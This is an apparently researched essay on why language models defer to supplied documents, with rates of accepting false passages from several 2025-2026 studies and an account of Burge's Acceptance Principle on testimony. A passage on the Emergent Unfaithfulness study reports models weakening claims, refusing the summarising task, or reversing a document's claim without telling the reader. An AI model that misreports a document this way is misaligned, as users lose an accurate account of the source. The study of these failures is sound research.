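The proof takes any model that reaches the error target with the shorter input. Given the longer input, a model with the same weights can ignore the extra text and give the same answers, so reaching the target never requires storing more and may require storing less. This shows what is possible, but training might not achieve it. The proof also concerns longer inputs, whereas the fine-tuning experiment always used eight documents and changed only their relevance. The explanation therefore depends mainly on further experiments.

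Some of this work examined which parts of the network changed during training. Transformers, the standard design for language models, alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers carry information from one part of the input to another, while feed-forward layers process each position separately. Earlier research associates stored facts with the feed-forward layers. Compared with fine-tuning on the questions alone, fine-tuning with eight supporting documents shifted the changes towards the attention layers in all 20 combinations of model size and subject.

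To check whether this shift mattered, the researchers fine-tuned the three smallest models on supporting documents twice, once updating only the attention layers and once only the feed-forward layers. The attention-only models did better with supporting documents, but they were 5.9, 10.0 and 12.0 points less accurate with misleading ones, and the gap was widest in the largest model.

Another experiment shows that useful context doesn't always have this effect. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained very small models from scratch on artificial tasks, with worked examples in the input, and then tested them with examples that followed a wrong rule. On tasks such as flipping the bits of a binary string, models trained with more examples in the input depended more on the examples at test time. On single-digit arithmetic, the number of examples made no difference. The models became dependent on the examples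 only in tasks where the average size of the training updates also fell as examples were added, which the researchers take as a sign that the examples offered a simpler solution than learning the rule. Reading comprehension fits this description well, because finding a name in a passage is usually easier than memorizing who did what.

### Instruction tuning can reduce deference

Gold passages are only a small part of most models' fine-tuning, and the rest can make them defer less to supplied text. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tracked how much models relied on supplied context during instruction tuning when it conflicted with their stored knowledge. Reliance rose at first, as one would expect from training that teaches a model to use what the user provides, then gradually fell. The decline began early in training, and scores on standard benchmarks kept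 improving while it happened, so a developer watching only the benchmarks would not notice it.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, tested whether eight open models from five families could retrieve a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park from a long, unrelated text. Many of the models did this almost perfectly before instruction tuning, and most did it less well afterwards. Much of the loss disappeared when the researchers removed the labels that mark which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. For example, Llama-2-13B-Chat recovered 92.1% of the key words with the labels and 95.8% without them.

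The labels also moved the models' attention away from the user's text and towards the assistant's words. Manually increasing attention on the user's text partly restored performance. The researchers trace the bias to examples the model could already answer without the context, and they found few examples in common open instruction-tuning datasets that required the context.

This test measures whether a model can find a sentence, not whether it would accept a false one, and overlooking a document is different from doubting it. Goyal and colleagues provide more direct evidence against the view that fine-tuning in general makes models defer. They measured behavior when the context conflicted with what the model had already learned, and found that reliance on the context fell as fine-tuning continued.

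The results fit together if what matters is whether the training examples require the context. In Uzunoglu and colleagues' experiment, supporting documents made each question easier, and the model learned to use them. In much general instruction data, the model can already answer from memory or the user supplies no document, so training strengthens its reliance on stored knowledge. This would also explain Longpre and colleagues' results, since their worst training passages forced the reader model to answer from memory. Training on gold passages makes a model more likely to defer to supplied documents, but how much the finished model defers depends on the rest of its training data.

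Finished models do ignore documents in some conflicts, but they also follow misleading ones. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* reports that Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 71% to 56% when key names in the documents were replaced, on a test that counts following the document as correct. Uzunoglu and colleagues found that misleading documents reduced the untuned Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 57.9% to 37.3%, on a test that counts resisting them as correct.

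### Deference from pretraining

The deference of the untuned Qwen3 models may well come from pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word of ordinary text. Most documents are consistent. A novel that names its heroine Anna on the first page still calls her Anna 300 pages later, and a history that dates a battle to 1415 rarely changes the date to 1420 in the next chapter. To predict such text well, a model has to rely on what the document has already stated, even when the statement is fictional or mistaken. The loss argument for gold passages applies here too, because when a document and the model's memory point to different next words, the actual next word usually fits the document.

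*When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that pretraining is enough. Its prompts state a false rule in a subject such as physics or history, give several worked examples that follow it, and then ask a question to which the real rule applies. The wording hints that the rule is someone's personal theory or an unsupported revision, but never calls it false. The paper's measure, which has the same form as the memorization ratio, is the share of answers that match reality among those that match either reality or the false rule.

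The Qwen3 base models, which are pretrained but not instruction-tuned, scored 27.6% at 0.6 billion parameters and 24.1% at 14 billion, so they chose the false rule's answer about three times out of four. Over the same range, their scores on a general test of learning from examples rose from 44.9% to 72.3%. Larger models were much better at working out the rule a prompt implies, but no better at judging whether it applied.

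In Li and colleagues' comparisons, removing the worked examples raised the score by about 30 points on average, while removing the statement of the false rule raised it by less than 8. The models were mostly continuing the pattern in the examples. A typical supplied document makes claims without a series of solved problems, so a false claim in one may have an effect closer to the smaller figure. A base model's pretraining text could also include exam papers with passages and questions, in which case some of the model's deference would come from reading comprehension.

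Uzunoglu and colleagues tested pretraining more directly, though on a smaller scale. They trained models of up to 750 million parameters on long, out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg and varied the context window, the amount of text a model could process at once. Performance on multiple-choice questions without supplied text improved up to a window of about 2,000 tokens, then declined. As the window grew, the training updates also shifted from feed-forward layers towards attention, as they had with supporting documents. Training on long, coherent text seems to make models rely more on supplied text and less on what they have memorized. The researchers did not give these models false documents, so the result is evidence of weaker recall and only indirect evidence of deference.

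Developers can also make models rely more on supplied text by changing the pretraining data. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) replaced the names of people, places and organisations in the pretraining text with placeholders. They then trained pairs of models, one on the original text and one on the anonymized version, with the same design, amount of data and later fine-tuning. The anonymized models could answer almost no factual questions from memory, but they did better than the ordinary models when the input contained the relevant text. After pretraining on 20 billion tokens, an anonymized model with 1.7 billion parameters answered 56.7% of SQuAD questions correctly, compared with 49.8% for the matching ordinary model.

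Since the anonymized and ordinary models then trained on the same SQuAD passages, the difference must come from pretraining. When given passages from a search system, the anonymized models also declined to answer 19% of Natural Questions items, compared with 11% for the ordinary models. Relying on documents for facts did not make them answer from every passage they received, although an irrelevant passage is easier to reject than a false one.

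### Deference as following instructions

Models may also defer to supplied text because they do what users ask, and supplying a document with a question is usually a request to use it. If so, models that look credulous are often just cooperating, and training on gold passages does little beyond teaching them what users expect. Models' answers changed when Zhou and colleagues asked for Bob's opinion, which showed how sensitive models are to what a prompt seems to request.

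Cooperation cannot be the whole explanation, because Li and colleagues' base models followed the false rule without any instruction tuning. Deference can also increase while instruction following gets worse. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, a chat model, on datasets whose answers depend on the context, it became more faithful to the context, but its instruction-following score fell by 37.9%. The score fell even when they compared only answers of similar length. Some of the gain in faithfulness came from learning the researchers' prompt format, so the comparison is imperfect, but a general habit of obedience would not produce this pattern.

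Cooperation probably explains more of the deference in finished chat models than in any of these experiments, because chat users often do want an answer from the document. It also partly excuses Uzunoglu and colleagues' models, which were given eight sentences chosen to bear on the question. Given their training, it was reasonable for them to treat the selection as helpful, but they were wrong to treat every such selection that way.

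### How far the training explains the deference

Uzunoglu and colleagues' results don't support the idea that models would defer only slightly without reading-comprehension training, as calling deference an artifact of that training suggests. If deference is measured by how much misleading documents lower performance, one round of training on supporting documents accounted for 11% of the final deference in the 14-billion-parameter model and up to 43% in the smaller models, with the highest share in the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter models. The rest was present before that round. However, the untuned models' earlier training may also have included gold passages, and nobody outside Alibaba can easily say how many.

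There is better evidence for a narrower claim, that training on context that is always right makes a model less able to tell when context is wrong. Li and colleagues tested methods that fine-tune a model on worked examples that always apply to the question that follows. These methods improved ordinary learning from examples, but they reduced accuracy on the misleading prompts by up to 15 points compared with the base model. Those prompts contained signs that the rule was someone's private theory, and the fine-tuned models were less influenced by these signs. The loss argument predicts this result for a model whose training context never misleads it, though the evidence comes from worked examples rather than gold passages.

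A decisive experiment would pretrain two identical models, include gold passages in the training of only one, and then test both on false documents that vary in how reliable they appear. Cohen and colleagues' matched pairs show that such a comparison is feasible at small scale. Until someone runs this experiment, the available evidence suggests that pretraining on coherent text gives models a tendency to defer to supplied text, training on gold passages strengthens it, and much general instruction tuning weakens it.

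## How readily do current models accept false documents?

Researchers can measure models' deference to documents by counting how often a model gives a false document's answer. The rates published in 2025 and 2026 vary widely, and differences between models explain only part of the variation. In one study, GPT-5.1 gave the false answer to 13% of questions under one set of conditions and 97% under another. The two sets of conditions differed mainly in whether the model already knew the true answer and what the prompt told it to do with the document.

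### Small models and planted names

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters without training them further. He altered gold passages much as Longpre and colleagues had, for example by changing a passage about the singer Tami Lynn into one about Anne Archer. He placed each altered passage among four others that did not contain the answer, and the models could answer or abstain.

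Of the models' 2,350 answers, 59.6% repeated the planted name or date, 36.2% were wrong in some other way, and 4.3% were correct.

These percentages leave out abstentions. With 532 questions, three models and five ways of encouraging caution, there were 7,980 chances to answer, and the models repeated the planted answer in about 18% of them. But two of the five methods checked the document against the model's own memory, which forced many abstentions. With a prompt that only allowed the models to abstain, they answered 41.6% of the questions on average. When the passages were irrelevant instead of false, the same prompt brought the answer rate down to 1% or less. The models could tell when an answer was missing, as training on data like SQuAD 2.0 would teach them to, but they were much worse at noticing when an answer was false.

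The 4.3% figure is weaker evidence of credulity than it looks. Without any documents, the models answered only 12.0% of these questions correctly, so they usually had no correct answer to abandon. The prompts for answering from the passages also included an instruction to use only the provided context. A model that followed this instruction perfectly would never have given the true answer, because none of the passages contained it.

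### Two ways to mishandle a health document

The false documents people encounter are longer and messier than passages with one name changed. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) uses web pages that people might find when looking for health advice. It has 81 yes-or-no questions, such as whether coffee can help you lose weight, and 920 pairs of pages that give opposite answers. The pages average 2,347 words, and the correct answers come from scientific evidence.

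The researchers first asked each question without a document, then again with a correct or an incorrect page. They defined two failure rates:

- Over-reliance on stored knowledge is the share of questions a model still answers wrongly with the correct page, among those it answered wrongly without a page.
- Vulnerability to misleading context is the share of questions a model answers wrongly with the incorrect page, among those it answered correctly without a page.

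Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an over-reliance rate of 66.5% and a vulnerability rate of 58.7%. Meditron3-8B, a version of the same model fine-tuned for medicine, had rates of 38.3% and 31.9%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models are more likely to fail by relying too much on memory than by believing a misleading page.

That conclusion depends on which cases each rate is calculated over. Meditron3-8B answered 82.4% of the cases correctly without a page, so its over-reliance rate covers only the remaining cases, fewer than a fifth of the total. Across all 920 cases, it kept a wrong answer despite a correct page in about 7% and gave up a right answer because of an incorrect page in about 26%. If correct and incorrect pages were equally common, it would be misled by an incorrect page more often than it would ignore a correct one.

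| Model | Accuracy without a page | With the correct page | With the incorrect page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.2% | 95.5% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | 97.5% | 64.5% |

Here too, the prompt told the models to answer from the document. A model that always followed this instruction would score close to 100% with correct pages and close to 0% with incorrect ones. GPT-4o scored 97.5% and 64.5%, so it usually departed from the incorrect pages. I think this is some evidence that it was checking the pages against what it had learned in training. However, the true answer is "no" in 73.5% of the cases, so a general bias towards "no" would produce part of the same pattern.

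### Questions the model could already answer

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, removed both complications. Their prompt did not tell the models how to use the context, and they counted only questions a model had answered correctly without the context. They tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on 959 multiple-choice questions, such as what a state's minimum wage was on a given date. One option was always "insufficient information".

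When the models had already answered a question correctly, a single false passage made them switch to its answer 75.4% of the time. Knowing the answer therefore gave these models little protection, at least when they had to reply with one letter and no reasoning. Some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses, since a model counted as knowing an answer after one correct response to a question with five options.

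In the same study, the models sometimes received a true passage about the wrong year, place or person instead of a false passage. It pointed to the same wrong answer, which they chose 29.3% of the time. This mistake is a failure of careful reading rather than credulity, since the passage was true. Some of the 75.4% may also come from careless reading.

The best evidence on larger commercial models comes from Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*. For each of 3,629 questions about news events, a Gemini model wrote passages, including one supporting the true answer and one supporting a false answer. The passages read like news reports but named no source. Each tested model first answered without a passage, which showed whether it already knew the answer.

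The default prompt warned that the context might be incorrect and told the model to give the answer it believed if the context contradicted its prior knowledge. A model that repeats the false answer is therefore not following instructions, at least when it could answer correctly without the context. The table gives the share of questions on which each model repeated the false answer. The questions cover events between January 2020 and April 2024, before the models' training data ended.

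| Model | Answer not known, default prompt | Answer known, default prompt | Answer known, told to check the passage but rely mainly on it | Answer known, warned and told to trust its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.4% | 33.1% | 70.4% | 12.9% |
| o4-mini | 53.8% | 21.9% | 82.3% | 13.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91.6% | 63.2% | 79.6% | 29.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.8% | 70.0% | 82.3% | 47.8% |
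| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.0% | 74.1% | 89.0% | 53.5% |

With the default prompt, every model accepted the false passage much less often on questions it had just answered correctly. GPT-5.1 and o4-mini accepted it least often, but GPT-5.1 still gave the false answer to a third of those questions.

Questions about events after training test default credulity most directly, because the models rarely had a stored answer and the passages gave no sign of reliability. All six models accepted most of the false passages, from 71.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 94.1% for GPT-4.1 mini. They accepted true passages at similar rates. Claude gave the passage's answer 71.6% of the time whether it was true or false, and GPT-5.1 gave it 86.9% of the time for true passages and 92.0% for false ones.

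A person reading a plausible news report about an unfamiliar event would probably accept it too. These rates show only that the models accept documents by default.

None of these studies measured how often the strongest models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, accept false documents. Wang and colleagues used both models to screen the questions in *MisleadQA*, but didn't test either one. Lai and Huang's table suggests that stronger models may resist false passages better when they know the answer. There is less reason to expect this for unfamiliar events, where GPT-5.1 accepted about as many false passages as GPT-4.1 mini.

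### Obedience or belief

Lai and Huang's other prompts show how much of the acceptance is due to following instructions. The third column of figures in the table comes from a prompt that asks the model to check whether the passage is sufficient and trustworthy, but also to use it as the main basis for its answer. On questions whose answers the models knew, this prompt raised acceptance in all five models, with o4-mini's rising from 21.9% to 82.3%.

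The researchers then compared four prompts on 902 of the most recent questions. Telling the models to prefer the passage, without asking them to check it, raised acceptance to about 97% in all five. Adding a request to check the passage lowered acceptance by 1.8 to 17.5 percentage points. The prompts also differed in other wording, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of either instruction.

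Much of this acceptance resembles the pupil's "Taiwan" on the worksheet. GPT-5.1 answered 552 questions about older events correctly under the default prompt but falsely under the checking prompt. Lai and Huang then gave it the same false passages with a warning that they might be deliberately misleading and an instruction to put its own knowledge first. This time it answered 546 of the 552 correctly, and o4-mini recovered 611 of 707. The models could usually still give the true answer after reading a false passage when the prompt asked for it.

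Under the default prompt, which asked for the answer the model believed, GPT-5.1 gave the false answer on 33.1% of known questions. Obedience doesn't explain these errors, because following the prompt would have meant giving the answer it remembered. The most likely explanations are that the passage persuaded the model or that its memory of the answer was weak. Lai and Huang can't tell which, because they tested each model's knowledge with a single response. Even so, 33.1% is a better estimate of how often GPT-5.1 believes a false passage about something it knows than the 70.4% measured when the prompt told it to rely on the passage.

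*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) asked for the model's own view more directly. It gave 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans thought of God as a judge in 1973. After each answer, it told the model that a named news site had given a particular figure and asked, "What do you think now?" When the model had been right and the site's figure was wrong, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its answer 53% of the time and GPT-5 kept its answer 92% of the time.

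GPT-5's rate is much better than the rate GPT-5.1 had in Lai and Huang's test, but the two tests are very different. A figure attributed to a website in one sentence is less persuasive than a fluent news report with supporting detail. The question also came from the user, so a model that changed its answer may have been agreeing with the user instead of believing the site.

These tests examined only the model's answer, not whether it relied on the false claim in later tasks that did not mention the document. The closest evidence is still Slocum and colleagues' experiment, which put false claims in the system prompt. The model used these claims when writing oven software but often dropped them when challenged.

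### What makes models more resistant

Knowing the answer helps most, as the gap between the first two columns of Lai and Huang's table shows. Similarly, Ashkinaze and colleagues found across five sets of questions that the more accurate a model's first answers were on a set, the more often its later changes moved it towards the truth rather than away from it. Outside information did the models most good on subjects they already knew well, but people usually look things up because they don't know them.

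Models can give up facts they know even without a document. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, led models to withdraw or reverse their claims about basic facts, including 2 + 2 = 4, using only appeals to friendship and general arguments for scepticism. Some newer models held out longer.

Implausible content lowers acceptance less reliably. When Setiawan inspected 200 of his altered passages, he judged 26 incoherent. One described a conflict between the Republic of Indonesia and the Samuel Adams Brewery instead of the Dutch Empire. A reader who checked for plausibility would reject these passages first. But the models' average answer rate rose only from 33.0% to 34.1% when Setiawan recalculated it using only the inspected passages that read acceptably, so the incoherent ones had barely made the models more cautious.

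His models abstained on 81.7% of questions that required combining two facts, compared with 52.4% of simpler questions. He suggests, but did not test, that changing a name in one passage may break its connection to the next step, creating an inconsistency that the models detect.

Larger models do take plausibility into account when asked to judge a claim. In Guan (2026), *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, six models read 20 weeks of river forecasts by two villagers, one of whom had been right 18 times and the other 10 times. They then rated explanations of other events in the village. Five of the models gave a natural explanation, such as a fever coming from the goat pens, 18 to 30 points more credence out of 100 when the better forecaster endorsed it. For an explanation involving spirits, the difference was at most 5.8 points. The models started with a very low opinion of the spirit explanations,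 and a good track record barely changed it.

Adding a true document also helps, though less than it should. In the *MisleadQA* test, adding a true passage reduced the rate at which models chose the false answer from 75.4% to 21.0%. With both passages present, however, the rate was 38.1% when the false one came first and only 3.9% when the true one did. The order of two passages is not evidence of which is right, so the models were not simply comparing the passages with each other and with what they knew. GPT-4o had a weaker bias toward the first document on the health pages, scoring 94.5% when the correct page came first and 81.1% when it came second.

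### Monitoring without being asked

Monitoring means staying alert to signs that a source is insincere or mistaken while accepting what it says. A person can do this without deciding to, for example by becoming suspicious when a stranger's story becomes inconsistent. A model that monitors would react to such signs even when the prompt doesn't mention reliability.

Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models barely reacted to the source of a claim. The study used 132 news sites with published reliability ratings. A model sensitive to reliability should change its answer more for a reliable site than for an unreliable one. Given the same question and the same error in the claim, the models did so 51% or 52% of the time, when chance would be 50%. Their updates followed a site's popularity slightly more than its reliability. Newer and larger models were no better at favoring reliable sites, though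 they were better at telling whether a claim would bring them closer to the truth.

Ignorance about the sites is only part of the explanation. When the researchers asked the models to rate each site before answering, the ratings correlated moderately with the published ones (0.41, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The models also started to use their own ratings, which correlated with the size of their updates at 0.46. They knew something about which sites were reliable, but mostly used that knowledge only after being asked for it. Guan's results with forecasters fit this account, because his prompts gave the models the track record and asked only for a judgement of credibility.

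Lai and Huang also looked for signs that a model noticed a conflict. They took 31 questions about recent events that o4-mini had answered correctly until the checking prompt led it to give the false answer. They then asked it to state what it knew, say whether the passage agreed, and answer again. In 27 cases it gave the false answer without mentioning its earlier answer or pointing out a conflict. The model had already failed on all 31 questions, so the result is weak evidence of how often it notices conflicts in general.

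The strongest evidence that models monitor documents unprompted comes from a task where monitoring was undesirable. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, asked models to summarise short documents that presented a claim as the finding of a large study. Each document had two versions, identical except that one made a claim the models agree with and the other made a conflicting claim. The models only had to report what the document said, so its truth should not have mattered.

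Every model trained to follow users' requests and avoid harm summarised the conflicting versions less faithfully, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. The largest gap was for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which summarised 66.7% of the conflicting documents faithfully. Depending on the model, the unfaithful responses weakened the claim, called it false, treated the document as fiction or refused the task. Some summaries reported the opposite of what the document said without telling the reader. On safety-related topics, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 did this in 46.9% of its summaries. The models must have been comparing the documents with what they had learned, without being asked to.

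This is a poor kind of monitoring. It was strongest on topics such as health misinformation and social bias, where a model trained to avoid spreading harmful material might react to the subject as much as to the falsehood. The models also summarised nearly all the documents faithfully on moral, political and open scientific questions, where they had no confident view.

When Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned step by step before writing, it faithfully summarised only 10.3% of the documents that conflicted with its beliefs, and only 42.4% of those making claims it agreed with. According to Zahraei and colleagues, it had become suspicious of correct claims that sounded surprising.

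The study counted one type of response to a conflicting document, an accurate summary with a separate disclaimer, as both faithful and alert. Google's Gemma 3 27B gave this response more often than the other models the researchers highlight, but in only 24.4% of cases.

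## What does Burge's Acceptance Principle say, and why does he hold it?

The models in these studies often accepted a claim when nothing in the input counted against it. Burge argues that people have a right to treat one another's claims similarly. He first made this argument in *Content Preservation* (1993) and has since revised parts of it.

Peter Graham's *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (2016) introduces the question with a conversation between strangers. One asks the other where she grew up. She says Spokane, and explains that it is in Washington State but has nothing like Seattle's weather. The listener has never heard of Spokane and has no particular evidence that she is or isn't trustworthy. Burge thinks he may simply believe her.

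The Acceptance Principle generalizes that answer. A person is entitled to accept a proposition that they find intelligible and that someone presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to.

### The wording

An entitlement is a right to believe something whether or not one has reasons for it. In 1993 Burge contrasted it with justification, which consists of reasons that a person has and can call on. Entitlements "need not be understood by or even accessible to the subject" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*). To show how people ordinarily take in what others tell them, Alvin Plantinga describes a father telling his five-year-old that Australia is a large country that takes up a whole continent (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Epistemology of Testimony*). The child believes it without reasoning that his father has usually been right before. If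 the Acceptance Principle is true, the child has a right to his belief, although he could not defend it and lacks the concepts he would need to try.

A hearer's entitlement comes from facts about his capacities and how they work. He need not know these facts or be relying on any evidence, though he may also have reasons. If the woman from Spokane produces an old school report with the city's name on it, her listener gains a justification and keeps his entitlement. Burge holds that a person is also entitled to every belief that he or she is justified in holding.

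*Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori* (Graham 2018) explains that by 2011 Burge had stopped using access to distinguish justification from entitlement. A justification now involves reasons that help produce the belief, whether or not the believer can state them, and an entitlement involves no such reasons. The child with his father still has an entitlement, because he draws no inference. Graham adds that a hearer can learn from testimony without first showing that it is reliable, but her capacity for taking it in must be reliable. That reliability makes the resulting belief knowledge when all goes well.

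Accepting a claim, in this sense, means believing it. Presenting something as true includes reporting, describing, certifying, agreeing and insisting as well as flat assertion, but not asking a question or reciting a line in a play. Hearers can make mistakes about this, such as taking a joke for a report, so Graham restates the principle in terms of what the hearer takes herself to have understood. Burge also defends a separate right to rely on one's own apparent understanding. If Alice says that Bob is on his way to the party, that right supports the hearer's belief that Alice said so. The Acceptance Principle supports the further belief that Bob is on his way.

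The claim must also be intelligible to the hearer, partly because nobody can believe a sentence without understanding it. The more important reason is that Burge's argument starts from the fact that the hearer understands the claim.

The last phrase makes the right provisional. The listener loses it if he has good enough evidence that the claim is false, or that the woman is lying or confused. These reasons, called defeaters, must outweigh the right to believe, so a faint doubt may not be enough. Having no evidence about her either way is not a defeater, but on the positive-reasons view the listener should then suspend belief.

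Critics can call this an unstable compromise. They argue that if evidence that a source is unreliable removes the right to believe it, then having no evidence that the source is reliable should remove it too. The argument adapts one that Laurence BonJour made about a person with unexplained clairvoyance. Green (2007), as described in the encyclopedia's article on testimony, replied with a comparison to the law of fraud. Courts do not find a victim's reliance on a swindler justified if the victim had good reason to disbelieve him, but they do not require the victim to have had positive evidence of his honesty. The comparison shows that people apply the first requirement without the second, and that doing so is workable, but not that this is the right theory of knowledge.

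### Reid's credulity and Burge's rationalism

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid held a well-known precursor of Burge's view. David Hume had argued that people trust testimony only because they have observed that reports usually match the facts. Reid replied that credulity would then be weakest in childhood and grow with experience, when in fact it is strongest in childhood and experience limits it. He concluded that nature disposes people to trust one another, and that they properly rely on this disposition before they have checked anybody's record.

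*Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori* places Burge in a line of philosophers running from Reid to C. A. J. Coady, and describes him as taking their view in a dramatic new direction. Reid's explanation concerns how nature has made human beings, but Burge thinks the right to accept what others say follows from what it is to be a rational source, and so would hold between any rational beings.

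Philosophers call a claim a priori if its support comes entirely from reason or understanding, not from sense experience, as with 5 + 7 = 12. Graham finds three claims in *Content Preservation*: that the Acceptance Principle is true, that it is a priori and necessarily true, and, most boldly, that some of the beliefs people form by accepting testimony are themselves a priori. If a mathematician reports a theorem she has proved, the hearer must hear her words, but Burge held in 1993 that the hearing only makes the belief possible and adds nothing to its support. On this view the hearer could know the theorem a priori, just as she does. Malmgren, in *A Priori Testimony Revisited*, calls this thesis "A Priori Testimony" and argues that the account of testimony Burge based it on is implausible.

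Burge had given up this thesis by 2011. He had inferred that a hearer's right to believe does not rest on perception, because she can keep that right even when her perception of the words fails in some way. He came to think that the right survives such failures only because people presume on a massive scale that their perception is reliable. He concluded that warrant from testimony is always at least partly empirical, meaning that it depends on sense experience. He kept the other two claims, and the rest of his argument concerns them.

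Graham compares the position to Kant's on morality. A person can agree that killing is wrong, other things being equal, without agreeing with Kant that the explanation lies in pure reason. Likewise, a person can agree that the listener may believe the woman from Spokane and still reject Burge's explanation of why. Burge supports the principle by reflecting on its content and on how people actually treat one another's claims. The argument that follows is meant to explain why the principle is true. Someone who doubts the principle will find that argument less persuasive than someone who already accepts the principle.

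### From intelligible speech to truth

The core of the argument is short:

1. Intelligible speech is a sign of a rational source.
2. A rational source is a sign of truth.
3. So intelligible speech is a sign of truth.

A sign, here, is something that allows exceptions. Smoke is a sign of fire even though a machine can make smoke.

The argument for the opening premise starts from what it takes to express a proposition. A noise means that it rains less in Spokane than in Seattle only if it ultimately comes from something that has beliefs and intentions and interacts with the world. Anything that has beliefs and intentions forms them for reasons, whether it reasons well or badly. So a listener who understands an utterance as a claim already has a sign that a rational being produced it, without having studied the speaker.

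The step from rationality to truth depends on what rational beings are like. They perceive, remember and infer, and they use these capacities to guide what they do. According to Burge, having these capacities means forming mostly true beliefs with them in the right conditions and being able to correct mistakes. A rational person also doesn't make assertions about matters she isn't competent to judge. So a sign that a speaker is rational is also a sign that what she says is true.

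Burge's argument relies only on connections between the ideas of understanding, reason and truth, not on how often people have told the truth in the past. Its conclusion, if it follows, is therefore a priori. The conclusion also applies to any rational source, which in Graham's illustration might be a Martian or an intelligent blob.

### The problem of rational lying

Graham writes that for a long time the argument did not persuade him. He could see why a rational being would have mostly true beliefs, but not why it would pass them on. A car dealer who hides a fault from a buyer may be reasoning well. If lying can be rational, evidence that a speaker is rational does not obviously show that the speaker is sincere.

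Burge raised this problem in 1993. He accepts that lying is sometimes in the liar's interest and therefore rational in that respect. But he thinks reason has two functions, helping a person get what she wants and presenting truth, whoever benefits. A lie sets these functions against each other, creating what Burge calls a "disunity among functions of reason". The dealer may be rational all things considered, but he falls short on one dimension of rationality.

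Burge holds that if a speaker has shown herself to be rational, a hearer may presume that she is rational in every respect unless something suggests otherwise. On his view, lying for personal advantage is a partial failure of rationality, so the hearer may also presume that she is sincere. The hearer loses that presumption once he has particular reason to suspect that a special interest is influencing what she says, as he would when a car dealer describes a car for sale.

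Burge supports the idea of a truth-presenting function by pointing out that reasons for belief don't depend on the believer's interests. Graham illustrates this with three examples. Two scientists are competing for a prize, and the result of an experiment will decide who wins. Once the result is in, both have the same reason to believe it, although one of them loses. A wife with ample evidence of her husband's affair may be happier if she deceives herself, but her thinking has still gone wrong. Someone who remembers a costly legal obligation is entitled to trust that memory, even if forgetting would have excused her.

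Burge thinks it is plausible at the outset that reason has such a function, and that this becomes more plausible on reflection. He does not claim that any of this is self-evident, and he notes that philosophers have coherently questioned whether reason has this function.

### Working normally in normal conditions

In later work, especially on perception, Burge set out a general theory of entitlement which Graham uses to restate the argument. It starts from the idea that anything with a function can perform that function well or badly. A tick, for example, has to find its way to a source of blood. Burge distinguishes four standards by which one could judge such a thing:

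- It succeeds on this occasion.
- It is working normally, as well as it can with its resources and in its circumstances, and isn't diseased or overloaded.
- It succeeds reliably overall.
- It is working normally on this occasion and succeeds reliably overall.

The function of our belief-producing capacities is to produce true beliefs, so the same standards apply to them. Burge equates the right to believe with meeting the last standard. That standard cannot require success every time, because people have a right to some false beliefs, such as those caused by a convincing optical illusion. But a person whose capacities are malfunctioning or distracted lacks the right, and so does anyone relying on a generally unreliable method.

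The standard doesn't specify where the capacity has to be reliable. Burge's answer is normal conditions, which are roughly the conditions that explain how the capacity was formed. Similarly, people judge a heart by how well it pumps inside a body, not outside one. For the capacity to understand speech, normal conditions include those in which the human language faculty evolved and those in which a person learned her own language. The theory therefore implies that hearers are entitled to accept what people present as true only if most of what people present as true in those conditions is true.

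Burge doesn't require the capacity to be reliable where the person is now, as many philosophers who tie the right to believe to reliability would, so the right can survive when conditions turn bad without the person noticing. Suppose the listener moves to a town whose residents routinely mislead newcomers. His capacity to understand and accept what he hears still works as it always did, and it would still be reliable in the normal conditions that formed it. He is entitled to believe the townspeople as long as he has no reason to suspect them. Burge extends this to a brain that is kept alive in a vat, fed false experiences, and never speaks to anyone. He holds that its beliefs about what people have told it may be warranted too.

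A right to believe does not guarantee that the people one is hearing from now are truthful. The newcomer is entitled to believe one resident after another, even though he will be wrong most of the time, until he catches the first few lies and so has stronger reasons not to believe.

Graham uses this framework to write out the full argument, with the answer to lying included:

1. A capacity with a function reliably fulfils it when working normally in normal conditions.
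2. If the capacity has more than one function, it fulfils all of them in those conditions.
3. Reason has a function of presenting truth to others, regardless of the speaker's interests.
4. Lying goes against that function.
5. So a rational speaker, working normally in normal conditions, is reliably sincere, and a hearer may presume that she is.

Burge's conclusion is a priori only if each of his premises is. Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle and the general framework, and agrees that speakers are reliably sincere in normal conditions, but he doubts whether reason alone explains why they are reliably sincere.

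### Functions that things rarely fulfil

Graham argues that the opening premise of the full argument is not true of functions in general. A rabbit's mechanism for detecting danger may be so sensitive that most of its alarms are false, but detecting danger is still its function, because missing a fox is far worse for the rabbit than running unnecessarily. Camouflage may have the function of hiding animals from predators even if most of them are eaten. A sperm cell's function is to fertilise an egg, and almost none do. Such things fulfil their functions often enough to explain why they exist, which may be much less than half the time. Graham compares them to a baseball player who gets a hit in 35% of his attempts and is one of the best in the league.

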